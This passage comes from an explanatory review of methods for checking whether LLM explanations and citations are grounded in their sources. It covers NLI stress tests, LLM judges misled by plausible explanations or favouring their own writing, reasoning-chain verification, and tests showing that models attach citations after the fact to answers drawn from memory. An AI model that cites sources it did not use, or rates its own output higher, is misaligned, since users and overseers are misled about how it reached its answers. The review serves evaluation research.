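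The true statement "No replacement recorded" did almost as much damage as the false one. Calling the record unverified, or warning that it was incomplete, restored most of the lost catches for every judge except Gemma, though Claude's gain was not statistically significant. False alarms also returned. Of 48 correct answers citing a document that a newer one amends but does not replace, GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged eight when given only the documents, none when also given the record, and eight again when the record came with the warning. The judges seem to have switched from relying on the record to relying on the documents, without weighing one against the other.

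The judges' reading of the documents was also shallow. They flagged replaced documents much more often when the old and new titles were nearly identical. Claude caught 30 of 33 replacements with near-identical titles but only 7 of 15 with different ones, and Gemma caught 29 of 33 and 2 of 15. Shah and colleagues note that resemblance is often good evidence of replacement among RFCs. It would be much weaker evidence among contracts, where an amendment can look nothing like the agreement it changes.

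### Small changes to the wording

NLI models have been stress-tested for longer. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a dataset in which the hypothesis uses only words from the premise but often doesn't follow from it. For example, "patients on placebo relapsed more often than patients on the drug" does not entail "patients on the drug relapsed more often than patients on placebo". Models trained on ordinary NLI data, including BERT, the standard text classifier of the time, labelled most pairs where the hypothesis didn't follow as entailment, because they had learned that shared words are usually a sign of support.

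Training on similar examples largely fixed this. MiniCheck's paired training documents serve the same purpose.

In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018), Naik, Ravichander and colleagues added phrases that leave the meaning unchanged. Appending "and true is true" to a hypothesis made models less accurate. So did appending "and false is not true", apparently because models associate negation with contradiction. The models did no better than guessing on questions about quantities. They are very old, so their error rates are weak evidence of how current verifiers perform. The tests are still useful because a sentence like S2 in the drug-trial explanation needs arithmetic, and an explanation of a "not mentioned" verdict is full of negations.

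Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) applied the idea to the metrics themselves in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* They found that a model using only superficial features of a summary could predict human labels about as well as some of the leading metrics. Correcting a factual error often did little to raise a summary's score, and harmless rewording changed some metrics' scores more. Most metrics also gave a summary a higher score when innocuous sentences were added to it. This is expected of a metric that averages over sentences, since padding raised the mean score of the drug-trial explanation as well.

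### A plausible explanation for a wrong answer

An explanation can also lead LLM judges to accept a wrong answer. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 judges questions about images, such as medical scans and charts, each with a proposed answer and an explanation. Of the proposed answers, 96 were wrong and 84 were correct. For each question, they changed only the explanation.

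| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

When given an explanation, the judges accepted more answers, both correct and wrong. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points because the gains on correct answers nearly offset the losses on wrong ones. An evaluator who looked only at overall accuracy would miss the change.

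Cai and colleagues separate two possible effects with *signal detection theory*, a method from psychology for studying yes-or-no decisions. Let *W* be the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects and *C* the share of correct answers that it rejects. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that *z*(0.5) = 0 and lower shares give negative values. Then

discriminability = *z*(*W*) − *z*(*C*)

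criterion = ½ [*z*(*W*) + *z*(*C*)]

Discriminability is how well the judge tells wrong answers from correct ones, and the criterion is how readily it rejects answers of either kind. The averages in the table give a discriminability of −0.19 + 0.73 = 0.54 and a criterion of −0.46 without an explanation, compared with 0.61 and −0.84 with a plain justification. The judges' ability to tell the answers apart hardly changed, but they accepted both kinds much more readily. Cai and colleagues' own calculation, which averages over individual judges, gives nearly the same shift.

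The judges' ratings depended on the content of the explanation, not its rhetoric. Generic filler made judges slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from a different question made them much stricter. The researchers also tried 41 persuasion techniques, including threats, which on average worked no better than a plain justification.

Explanations also misled judges that could answer the question themselves. On 70 easy questions, the judges answered correctly 93% of the time when asked directly. They rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers without an explanation, and 77% of those with a persuasive one.

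Two of the 14 judges did not become more lenient when wrong answers came with a plain explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rejection rate for wrong answers rose from 61.5% without an explanation to 67.7% with one, and GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 28.1% to 38.5%. Luna did become more lenient on a second set of images.

The researchers tried five changes to the prompt on ten judges. The two that worked best were telling the judges to be conservative, which increased the rejection of wrong answers by 25% on average, and telling them to answer the question before judging, which increased it by 13%. But results varied by judge. The conservative instruction raised Gemma 3 12B's rejection rate by 22.7 points and lowered InternVL3.5-8B's by one point.

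The study used images, so the effect might be weaker when the judge can compare text with text. It still matters for groundedness ratings, because a judge rating a whole explanation assesses the verdict and the argument for it together. Checking one sentence at a time should reduce the problem by separating the verdict from its supporting rhetoric, but nobody has tested that here.

### Judges that prefer their own writing

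A judge may also favour an explanation because of who wrote it. This is hard to measure, since a strong model that gives its own outputs high scores could be right about them. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, therefore compare the judge's scores with human ones. In simplified form, their model is

judge's score = *a* + *b* × human score + *g* × (1 if the judge wrote the text, otherwise 0)

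where *a* allows for a judge that is generally lenient, *b* is how closely it follows human opinion, and *g* is the bonus it gives itself. Suppose that *a* is 0, *b* is 0.8 and *g* is 0.25. For two texts that humans score at 0.5, the judge gives its own 0.65 and the other 0.40. The full model has a similar term for texts by other models from the same company, and allows for differences between the qualities being rated.

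Nine models answered 596 prompts and then graded all the answers, and three people rated each answer. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no such bias, and Llama 3 8B was biased against its own answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also favoured answers from other models made by their own companies.

These estimates may be somewhat too high for strong models. The human scores were noisy (Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement statistic similar to kappa, averaged only 0.28), so adjusting for them doesn't fully correct for answer quality. If a strong model's answers are better than the human scores indicate, the estimate counts the remaining difference in quality as self-preference. That would fit the results for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 8B, but not GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model that still favoured itself.

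The judges rated six qualities, including faithfulness to the input, and the main result pools all six. So the study doesn't establish how much self-preference affects groundedness in particular. The self-preference bonus of about 3% in FACTS Grounding is more direct evidence. Averaging over judges from several companies reduces this bonus but doesn't remove it.

### Rewording the prompt

A judge's rating should not change when its prompt is reworded without changing the task. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026), five models judged the same outputs using an original prompt and four paraphrases. Human annotators confirmed that the paraphrases described the same task.

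Groundedness, rated from 1 to 5, was the most stable of the qualities tested. Agreement between the five prompts, measured by Fleiss' kappa, averaged 0.69 for groundedness, 0.47 for correctness and 0.26 to 0.39 for the other qualities. For comparison, repeating one prompt gave 0.89, and human raters given the reworded instructions reached 0.80.

| Judge | Agreement between prompts on groundedness |
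|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.90 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 |

Kimi K2.5 was as consistent across different prompts as the average judge was when given the same prompt repeatedly. GPT-4o was much less consistent, although Fleiss' kappa slightly exaggerates the problem because it treats a 4 and a 5 as being as far apart as a 1 and a 5. The choice of judge evidently matters a good deal, and a judge's consistency is easy to check with a few paraphrases of the prompt.

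Rewording the prompt can also change which of two models scores higher. When two models were ranked by how correctly they answered one set of questions, their order changed in 43% of comparisons between prompts. The researchers didn't report a similar test for groundedness.

To address this, they use all five prompts and combine the ratings. Averaging raised the correlation with human scores from 0.42 to 0.54 on one dataset, from 0.47 to 0.55 on another and from 0.49 to 0.54 on a third. Keeping only ratings that more than half of the prompts produced gave even higher correlations, up to 0.63. That comparison is unfair because it drops the items without a majority rating, which are likely to be the hardest.

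None of the three datasets concerns groundedness, so the gain for groundedness ratings is unknown. It is probably smaller, because there is less instability to remove. Subasic and colleagues also acknowledge that repeating the same prompt five times might have produced some of the improvement. Another version of their method uses a small classifier to predict which ratings need the extra prompts, which cuts the number of calls from five to about two.

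### Changing what the judge sees

The text a judge is given matters more than the wording of its prompt. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, ran the same judges with and without the source. On LLM-AggreFact, three judges had a balanced accuracy of 56.5% to 58.7% without it and 77.5% to 79.5% with it. The most expensive of the three cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but paying more improved accuracy very little compared with supplying the source.

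In one of their examples, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the system wrongly replied that the passages it had retrieved did not give a cost. Without the passages, the judge found no fault with this cautious answer in three attempts. When it could read them, it pointed to one that gives a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

Few people would ask a judge to rate groundedness without the source, but many give it the wrong material or too much of it. Kumar and colleagues tested several variations:

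| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| A correct reference summary beside the news article | Lost 82% of the precision that the article had added |
| The reference summary instead of the article | Balanced accuracy of 55.2%, against 56.5% with neither |
| A plausible but wrong document | False alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer |
| The source among ten irrelevant documents | Found 2 to 5 percentage points fewer errors |
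| Only the most relevant 11% of the source | Found 98% as many errors as with the whole source |
| Numbered source sentences, with a citation required for each complaint | False alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer |

The reference summary probably does harm because there are many good ways to summarise an article. A judge that compares a summary with the reference may treat every difference as an error, including true details that the reference left out. A reference helped on questions with a single short answer.

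The 11% result counts only the errors that the judge found, so it doesn't show that the judge can handle long documents accurately with less computation. A judge could score well by rejecting good sentences whose evidence was in the missing 89%. The method also depends on selecting the right passages, which is hardest for a claim that the source never mentions.

Several of these figures have a further weakness, which is that they rely on a small language model to decide whether an error the judge described in its own words matched one that people had marked. By that method, giving the judge the source raised the share of errors found from 65% to 91%. By a stricter method based on quoted text, it lowered the share from 95% to 92%, apparently because a judge without the source quoted so much of the answer that it included the errors by accident. A check with a second model mostly supported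 the first method on retrieval-based answers. The LLM-AggreFact results avoid this problem because the judge only labels each claim. Kumar and colleagues also recorded 83 predictions beforehand and tested 81, of which only 32 held as strongly as predicted.

They also compared the LLM judge with a DeBERTa NLI model that linked each claim to sentences of the source. On grounded answers, the NLI model found 92.7% of the errors, compared with 91.5% for the LLM, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. On summaries, which paraphrase more, the NLI model's balanced accuracy was 52.2%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

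Acting on poor feedback can make a system's responses worse. In one experiment, models' initial responses met 84% of the requirements in their instructions. After the models revised them using feedback from a judge that had not seen the instructions, the responses met 70%. They met 87% when the models were told to revise without any feedback, and 90% when the models were given an exact list of their failures. In a similar test on question answering, where the judge saw the question but not the source, the revised answers were also worse than the originals.

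## Reasoning steps and omissions that the scores miss

An explanation can fail even when every statement in it matches the source. The conclusion may not follow from the statements, or the explanation may leave out a fact that would change the verdict. Most of the benchmarks described so far label statements one at a time, so they contain little evidence about either problem. Datasets that annotate whole reasoning chains contain more.

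### Facts and inferences in REVEAL

Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, introduced REVEAL, a set of 1,002 reasoning chains with 3,360 steps in total. Three language models wrote the chains in answer to 704 questions on general knowledge, sport and numerical estimation. Annotators sorted the steps into two main types, though some steps belong to both:

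- An **attribution step** states a fact that needs a source. Annotators compared it with up to three Wikipedia paragraphs and labelled it fully supported, partially supported, contradicted or unsupported.
- A **logic step** draws an inference from the question or from earlier steps. Annotators labelled it correct or incorrect, on the assumption that the facts in earlier steps were true.

In one example, a chain gives Texas's population as 39.53 million and California's as 39.24 million, then concludes that Texas has more people. The figure for Texas is wrong, but the conclusion follows from the two figures, so it counts as a correct logic step.

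The models that wrote the chains were better at inferences than at facts. They got 87.5% of their logic steps right, while 43.8% of their attribution steps had full support. The verifiers had more trouble with inferences than with facts, as their macro-F1 scores in the table show.

| Verifier | Attribution steps | Logic steps |
|---|---|---|
| T5 (the NLI model from *TRUE*) | 88.4 | 47.3 |
| PaLM-2-L | 85.9 | 77.6 |
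| Flan-PaLM-540B | 85.1 | 68.6 |
| GPT-3 | 81.4 | 59.4 |
| Flan-UL2-20B | 65.2 | 59.4 |

The NLI model was the best at verifying facts but the worst at verifying inferences. About four-fifths of the logic steps in the test were correct, so a verifier that accepted every step would score about 44, only three points below the NLI model. The NLI model mostly erred by rejecting valid inferences, while the LLMs accepted too many invalid ones. Some of the rejections could be due to the published template for this task, which supplies the earlier steps but not the question. A step such as "So the answer is no" is hard to assess without it.

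All of these verifiers are several years old, and current LLMs are surely better at checking inferences. A high score on LLM-AggreFact isn't evidence of that, because the benchmark seems to include only the REVEAL steps that state facts. Sources support 23% of the claims in its REVEAL portion. That is close to the figure for attribution steps in REVEAL itself, where the retrieved paragraph fully supported the step about 25% of the time, and far below the 87.5% of logic steps that were correct.

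Annotators agreed only moderately on the labels (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49 for attribution and 0.46 for logic). Jacovi and colleagues set aside the 18% of chains on which annotators disagreed most, so the verifiers were tested on the clearer cases.

### Choosing the premise for an inference

A valid inference can score near zero because the usual entailment procedure compares it with the wrong text. In the drug-trial explanation, S5 ("The trial therefore does not support the claim") follows from two facts, that nobody over 75 took part (S3) and that the claim is about people over 75. No single source sentence contains both.

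A missing premise is a common reason for a failed check, even in human reasoning. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) used Z3, an automatic theorem prover, to check 1,305 steps in human-written derivations. When the prover had only the premises cited for a step, 230 steps failed. When it had all the premises of the original problem, 191 of those 230 passed.

Jacovi and colleagues examined 40 attribution steps from REVEAL that had no support in the retrieved paragraphs, and found that 21 were true. For 13 of those 21, the paragraphs were relevant, but a reader had to add reasoning or background knowledge, such as which football clubs play in Spain's La Liga.

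An obvious remedy is to add the earlier steps of the explanation to the premise. This lets valid inferences pass, but it also lets one false step support the next. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) illustrates both effects with an artificial puzzle. The source is a list of rules such as "VD → H3", meaning that anyone who has VD can derive H3. No rule in the source leads from AZ to SG.

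| Step | Correct label | Source only | Source and all earlier steps | Source and verified steps (ARES) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use VD → H3 to derive H3 | Sound | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Use H3 → AZ to derive AZ | Sound | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Use AZ → SG to derive SG | Unsound | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Use SG → C6 to derive C6 | Unsound | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The first step fails when the premise contains only the source, because the step depends on VD, which was derived in an earlier step. The last step passes when the premise also contains all earlier steps, because those steps include the incorrect claim that SG holds.

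The method in the last column, ARES, tries to keep the benefit without the risk:

1. Start with the source as the premise.
2. Calculate the probability that the premise entails the next step.
3. Add the step to the premise with that probability, and otherwise discard it.
4. Continue to the end of the chain, then repeat the whole pass many times. A step's score is its average entailment probability.

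Suppose a sentence after S4 in the drug-trial explanation reads "The drug would therefore stay in the body longer in people over 75." An NLI model might give this a probability of 0.95 if S4 is in the premise and 0.02 if it isn't. S4 has a probability of 0.03, so it joins the premise in 3% of passes. The new sentence therefore scores 0.03 × 0.95 + 0.97 × 0.02, or about 0.05, instead of the 0.95 it would score if S4 were always in the premise.

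On long artificial chains with GPT-4o-mini as the entailment model, ARES reached a macro-F1 of 0.90, compared with 0.62 for checking each step against the source alone and 0.49 for checking it against the source plus all earlier steps. On two sets of more natural chains, ARES's lead over the method that uses all earlier steps was much smaller (0.64 against 0.60, and 0.71 against 0.70). The ARES paper says that natural chains contain few carried-over errors and that annotators don't always label them.

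The "guarantees" in the paper's title cover only sampling error. For a chain of ten steps, 265 passes keep that error below 0.1 with 90% probability, but more passes won't correct the entailment model's mistakes about a step.

Datasets also differ in how they label a valid step that rests on a false one. REVEAL accepts the step if the earlier mistake was a wrong fact, and leaves it unlabelled if the earlier mistake was a wrong inference. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025), the judge is prompted to assume that the premises are correct. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of mathematical solutions, counts any step based on an incorrect step as incorrect. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which covers reasoning about sound recordings, rejects a step only if it uses the earlier error to advance the argument.

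If the first of five steps makes a false claim and the other four follow from it, the share of correct steps is 80% under REVEAL's rule and 0% under Hard2Verify's. Hard2Verify's rule seems better for measuring groundedness, since a source doesn't support conclusions drawn from an invented fact. REVEAL's is more useful for finding where the reasoning went wrong.

### Broken inferences and deleted steps

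In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) tested whether LLM judges would notice errors inserted into sound reasoning. They started with 450 math solutions in which human annotators had approved every step. An LLM then rewrote one step in the middle of each solution so that it looked plausible but no longer followed, for example by changing "add 19x" to "subtract 19x".

In the first test, the judges saw the rewritten step and everything before it. In the second, they saw the whole chain and had to find the first bad step. The researchers repeated both tests on the original solutions to measure false alarms.

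| | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken steps flagged | 82.7% | 94.7% | 92.0% |
| Sound steps flagged | 11.4% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| Broken chains flagged | 89.3% | 88.4% | 94.2% |
| Sound chains flagged | 54.9% | 49.3% | 40.4% |
| Broken step correctly located | 57.6% | 55.8% | 68.0% |

The judges were much more accurate when they judged one step at a time. Balanced accuracy was 91% on single steps and 77% on whole chains for o4-mini, and 86% and 67% for GPT-4.1. REVEAL found a similar gain for GPT-3, whose macro-F1 for whole chains doubled from 36 to 72 when it combined separate decisions about each step.

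The judges were worse at detecting missing steps than broken ones. Mittal and Arike deleted between 10% and 70% of the middle steps and asked the judges to rate the completeness of the reasoning from 0 to 4. The average ratings were between 3.75 and 3.90 with 10% deleted, and still between 2.91 and 3.29 with 70% deleted. GPT-4.1 produced reference ratings with the complete solution and the deleted steps in view, and these fell from 3.47 to 2.17. The judges' ratings correlated only weakly with the reference ratings (at most 0.33).

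Some of the credit the judges gave to solutions with missing steps may be deserved, though. Steps are deleted only from the middle of the chain, so a typical 13-step solution still has seven steps at the highest deletion level. Many steps in a mathematical solution are routine enough for a reader to supply. The reference ratings also come from a model that had seen the deleted steps, which probably made the gaps look larger. A test using human ratings of chains that reason from documents would be more informative.

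### Omitted evidence

Leaving out a piece of evidence can be worse than leaving out a step, because the reader can't supply it without going back to the source. Suppose a model wrongly gives the verdict "supported" in the drug-trial example and writes only this:

> The trial enrolled 240 adults. Twelve people on the drug relapsed, compared with 24 on placebo.

Both sentences are nearly copied from the source, so their mean entailment score would be about 0.98. The correct explanation scored 0.59 without its verdict sentence. The wrong explanation scores higher because it only quotes the source, and leaving out the fact that nobody over 75 took part doesn't lower its score.

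Judges can be one-sided in this way even when they are given all the evidence. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested four judges, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on 150 claims from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset. The claims were labelled "conflicting" because some of the evidence supports them and some refutes them. The judges could answer "supported", "refuted", "conflicting" or "not enough evidence". When the prompt told them not to pick a side if the evidence conflicted and gave three worked examples, they still chose "supported" or "refuted" for 21% to 48% of the claims. With a neutral prompt, they did so for 59% to 64%.

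The judges could often detect the conflict. When Xu asked in a fresh conversation whether the evidence was two-sided, two of them answered yes for about two-thirds of the claims they had got wrong.

Some of these errors are debatable. For example, the evidence on whether face masks cause hypoxia refutes the claim for healthy people but adds a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. An earlier panel of three judges answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96, and many fact-checkers would agree. Nobody has independently confirmed AVeriTeC's "conflicting" labels, so the true error rates may be lower. Still, an explanation that quoted only the finding about healthy people would be fully grounded but omit the qualification that matters to patients with lung disease.

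### From the explanation to the verdict

Another possible check is whether a judge's explanation supports its verdict. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), twelve LLM judges compared pairs of responses in seven languages on five criteria, such as truthfulness and relevance, and explained each choice. An NLI model then inferred from the explanation alone which response the judge had preferred. Human annotators did the same for 390 explanations in English, Norwegian and Urdu.

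When a judge's verdict disagreed with the human label, the annotators inferred the judge's verdict from 87% of the explanations and the human label from only 2%. Most of the rest were unclear. NLI inferred the judge's verdict from 70% of the same explanations and the human label from 14%, so it made the judges' explanations look less consistent with their verdicts than they were.

An explanation that leads clearly to its verdict is therefore little reassurance that the verdict is right. Part of the consistency is trivial, because many explanations simply name the better response. But when the researchers masked such wording, NLI still recovered the judge's verdict from 59% of the explanations for wrong verdicts. ("Wrong" here means different from the choice of a single annotator, whose label a second person reviewed.)

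Mikhailov and colleagues also ran NLI in the opposite direction, which measures omission. The premise is the judge's explanation, and the hypotheses are the sentences of a human explanation of the same comparison. A human reason that the judge left out should have a low entailment probability. Average coverage ranged from 23% to 39% across judges and was lower for wrong verdicts (21% to 23%) than for correct ones (36% to 39%). However, this measure needs a human explanation for every item, and it penalises a judge that gives different but equally good reasons. The researchers didn't validate it against human judgements.

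Models often appear to give good reasons that differ from an expert's. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026) gave three models 84 false health claims, each misrepresenting a real scientific study. When a model correctly rejected a claim, GPT-5 turned the model's explanation into a graph linking the claim to the study's methods and findings, and then to a premise and a named fallacy, such as a hasty generalisation. The researchers split each graph into one line of reasoning per fallacy and compared these lines with an expert's published review.

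| Model | Lines of reasoning | Match the expert's | Not grounded in the study | Grounded but inadequate | Accepted overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 158 | 19.0% | 6.3% | 12.0% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 127 | 10.2% | 8.7% | 11.0% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84 | 11.9% | 6.0% | 7.2% | 86.9% |

Few lines of reasoning matched the expert's. Ghafoor and colleagues checked separately whether the others were grounded in the study, relevant to the claim and sufficient for the verdict, and accepted most of them. For every model, more lines failed on relevance or sufficiency than on grounding. All the lines in the "inadequate" column would have passed if judged on a groundedness score alone.

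The acceptance rates are probably too high. The three models that wrote the explanations also judged their relevance and sufficiency. In addition, one of the researchers rechecked components that had failed the grounding test, knowing which model had written them, which raised the share of non-matching lines counted as grounded by 12 to 32 percentage points. Even so, an explanation isn't necessarily wrong because it differs from the expert's reasoning.

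### Verdicts of absence

A model that answers "not mentioned" usually has no passage to cite. The drug trial case is unusual because its source states that no one over 75 took part. If the report gave no ages, a correct explanation would have to state that the ages are missing, and no sentence in the report would entail that.

The evidence scores in *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence* (Nayakanti, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cover only 1,188 of the 2,091 test items. The study uses ContractNLI, in which a model checks 17 fixed statements against each contract and answers "entailment", "contradiction" or "not mentioned". The prompt tells the model to give word-for-word quotations, but to return an empty list when the answer is "not mentioned". The dataset marks no evidence for those items either, so the evidence scores exclude them. The model must also write a short explanation, which is the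 only justification for a "not mentioned" verdict, but none of the study's measures covers it.

The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter model on explanations that reached the recorded verdict, choosing those whose quotations best matched the contract. Its accuracy rose from 74.7% to 79.7%, a net gain of 104 correct answers. It answered 113 more "not mentioned" items correctly and nine fewer of the others, so the whole net gain came from items whose evidence nobody had scored. The model's quotations improved on the scored items, but this was separate from the gain in accuracy.

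Accuracy was also a poor indicator of how well a model quoted the evidence on the scored items. GPT-5.2 answered 80.8% of all items correctly, but its quotations matched the human-marked evidence no better than those of the untrained 9-billion-parameter model (an F1 of 0.493 for both). Gemma-4-31B was slightly less accurate (78.6%) but had a higher F1 of 0.625.

Checking a "not mentioned" verdict properly means searching the whole source for anything that supports or refutes the claim. An NLI model could compare the claim with every passage and confirm that none entails or contradicts it, but each comparison adds a chance of error. The median contract has 71 passages. If the model wrongly found support or contradiction in 1% of irrelevant passages, and its errors were independent, it would reject a correct "not mentioned" verdict on a contract of that length about half the time. An LLM judge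 can read the whole contract at once, but the PARCEL results suggest that judges find missing support harder to recognise than contradiction. In Xu's study, judges also gave a firm verdict on claims with insufficient evidence about as often as on claims with conflicting evidence.

The table below shows how the two kinds of score treat each type of sentence and error. Its entries apply when the entailment score uses one source sentence at a time as the premise and the judge reads the whole source and the claim.

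| Sentence or error | Entailment score | Groundedness rating |
|---|---|---|
| Restatement of the source (S1) | High | Supported |
| Combination of source facts (S2) | Low | Supported, if the judge does the arithmetic |
| True outside knowledge (S4) | Low | Should be unsupported, but judges often accept it |
| Valid inference (S5) | Low, unless earlier steps join the premise | Usually supported |
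| Invalid inference from grounded facts | Low, like a valid inference | Often caught when the judge checks one step at a time |
| Valid step built on a false one | Low, but high if all earlier steps join the premise | Depends on the rubric |
| Missing reasoning step | No penalty | Small penalty, if the rubric covers completeness |
| Missing counter-evidence | No penalty | No penalty, unless the rubric covers omissions |
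| Verdict that does not follow from the explanation | No penalty if the evaluator leaves out the verdict sentence | Caught only if the rubric covers the link to the verdict |
| Correct statement that something is absent from the source | Low | Supported, if the judge searches the whole source |

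## Whether the model used the evidence it cites

Entailment scores and groundedness ratings compare an explanation with a source, so they cannot show that the model used the source to reach its verdict. A model could reject the drug-trial claim because it associates old age with slow drug clearance, then quote the sentence about age and still receive the highest score.

To find out what a model relied on, researchers change something it reads, run it again and see how the output changes.

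### Citations attached after the fact

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the document was among those supplied, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. A faithful citation should also stay where it is when someone adds irrelevant text to a different document. The researchers tested this on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer with citations:

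1. The model answered questions from five Wikipedia passages and cited them.
2. The researchers copied a cited statement, usually a few words such as "Emperor penguin", onto the end of another passage.
3. The model answered again, and they checked whether it now cited the doctored passage for that statement.

The model cited the doctored passage in 12% of cases when the passage came from a random document, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. These figures cover only the 63% to 70% of reruns in which the statement reappeared.

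*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, by planting four words from its answer in a relevant but uncited passage. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon. Citations moved in 9% to 15% of cases on three sets of Wikipedia questions and in 3% on web text. These rates count every rerun. Counting Command R+'s reruns the same way would lower its rate from 57% to no less than about 36%, so most of the gap between the two models must have another cause.

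They also reran the test without the planted words, which showed that counting any citation of the doctored passage is misleading. Counted that way, passages the model had already cited for something else have rates of 79% to 90%, but the rate without the planted words is 100%, because the researchers chose those passages for having a citation. When they counted only citations attached to the planted claim, the rate was 11% to 20%. Wallat and colleagues describe counting in this stricter way, so their 55% probably doesn't have the same flaw.

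Planting shows that models place citations partly by matching words. It doesn't show that the answer came from memory, because the supporting passage is still there and the model could have read the answer in it but cited another. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that a model told to answer from the passages might reasonably cite the altered passage, since the planted words are now in it.

### Altering the cited fact

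In a more direct test, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026, *Cited but Unused*) took answers that contained a number, usually a year, replaced that number with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the model the question again. If the model gives the false number, it used the passages, and if it repeats the original, it used its memory.

| Model | Answers from memory |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% |
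| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% |

The four largest models attached citations to 89% to 100% of their answers from memory, about as often as to their other answers.

Abbas and colleagues also tested whether an NLI model could identify which answers came from memory. Its ROC-AUC was between 0.45 and 0.55, no better than chance. They attribute this to a model answering from memory and then choosing a citation that agrees with its answer. That can't be the reason here, because the edit had removed the original number from every passage. A good verifier would have flagged these answers as contradicting the passages, so the result mainly shows that this verifier was weak. Their explanation does hold for unedited passages, where memory and source give the same year and there is no contradiction to detect.

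Comparing a model's confidence in the number with and without the passages worked better (the average ROC-AUC was 0.79). But this measures what the model knows, not what it used, and being able to answer from memory is poor evidence that a model did so. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number unaided for 220 claims, yet it followed the edited passage for 191 of them.

### Testing the drug-trial verdict

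The same kind of test works on a verdict. An evaluator removes or alters the cited evidence, reruns the model and checks whether the verdict changes. In the drug trial example, the evaluator would alter the sentence "No one over 75 took part."

Changing it to "Half were over 75" leaves the correct verdict the same, because the relapse counts still combine all ages.

| Third sentence of the source | Correct verdict on the claim | Correct reason |
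|---|---|---|
| "No one over 75 took part." | Not mentioned | The trial excluded the age group |
| "Half were over 75." | Not mentioned | The source gives no separate results for the age group |
| Sentence deleted | Not mentioned | The source doesn't give ages |
| "Everyone was over 75." | Supported | Relapses halved in a trial of this age group |

The "half" version is still useful for checking the explanation. If the model again writes that the trial included no one over 75, its explanation no longer matches the source. The verdict is informative only if the edit changes the right answer, as "Everyone was over 75" does. A model that relied on the age sentence should then switch to "supported", while one that relied on drug clearance probably would not.

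Deleting a passage is often uninformative outside this example too. Abbas and colleagues measured how much removing a passage lowered the probability of an answer, and found that the drop only weakly indicated where the answer came from (ROC-AUC of 0.54 to 0.67). A model can often still produce the answer from another passage or from memory.

Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, ran tests of this kind on legal verdicts from seven open-weight models. They kept the facts of a case the same and changed the legal authority in the question, for example from the right to private life to the ban on torture. The models named the authority they were asked about in 67% to 100% of outputs. Their verdicts changed in 30% to 77% of human-rights and US Supreme Court cases and in 43% to 50% of contract questions.

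An unchanged verdict can be correct, since the facts of a case may violate neither right. The fairest figures therefore come from the 12 contract cases where the right answer did change. The models changed their verdicts in 50% to 67% of these cases, but ordinary mistakes could produce rates this low. Accuracy on the contract questions was between 58% and 77%. If a model is right 70% of the time on each of two yes-or-no questions with opposite answers, and its errors are independent, it changes its verdict in 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of cases. The same calculation with the models' own accuracies gives about 51% to 65%, close to what Sadhu and colleagues found.

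The test also needs a baseline for harmless edits. Changing the authority altered 31% to 59% of the human-rights verdicts, but merely rewording the question altered 14% to 23%, so the first range alone overstates how much the verdict depends on the authority.

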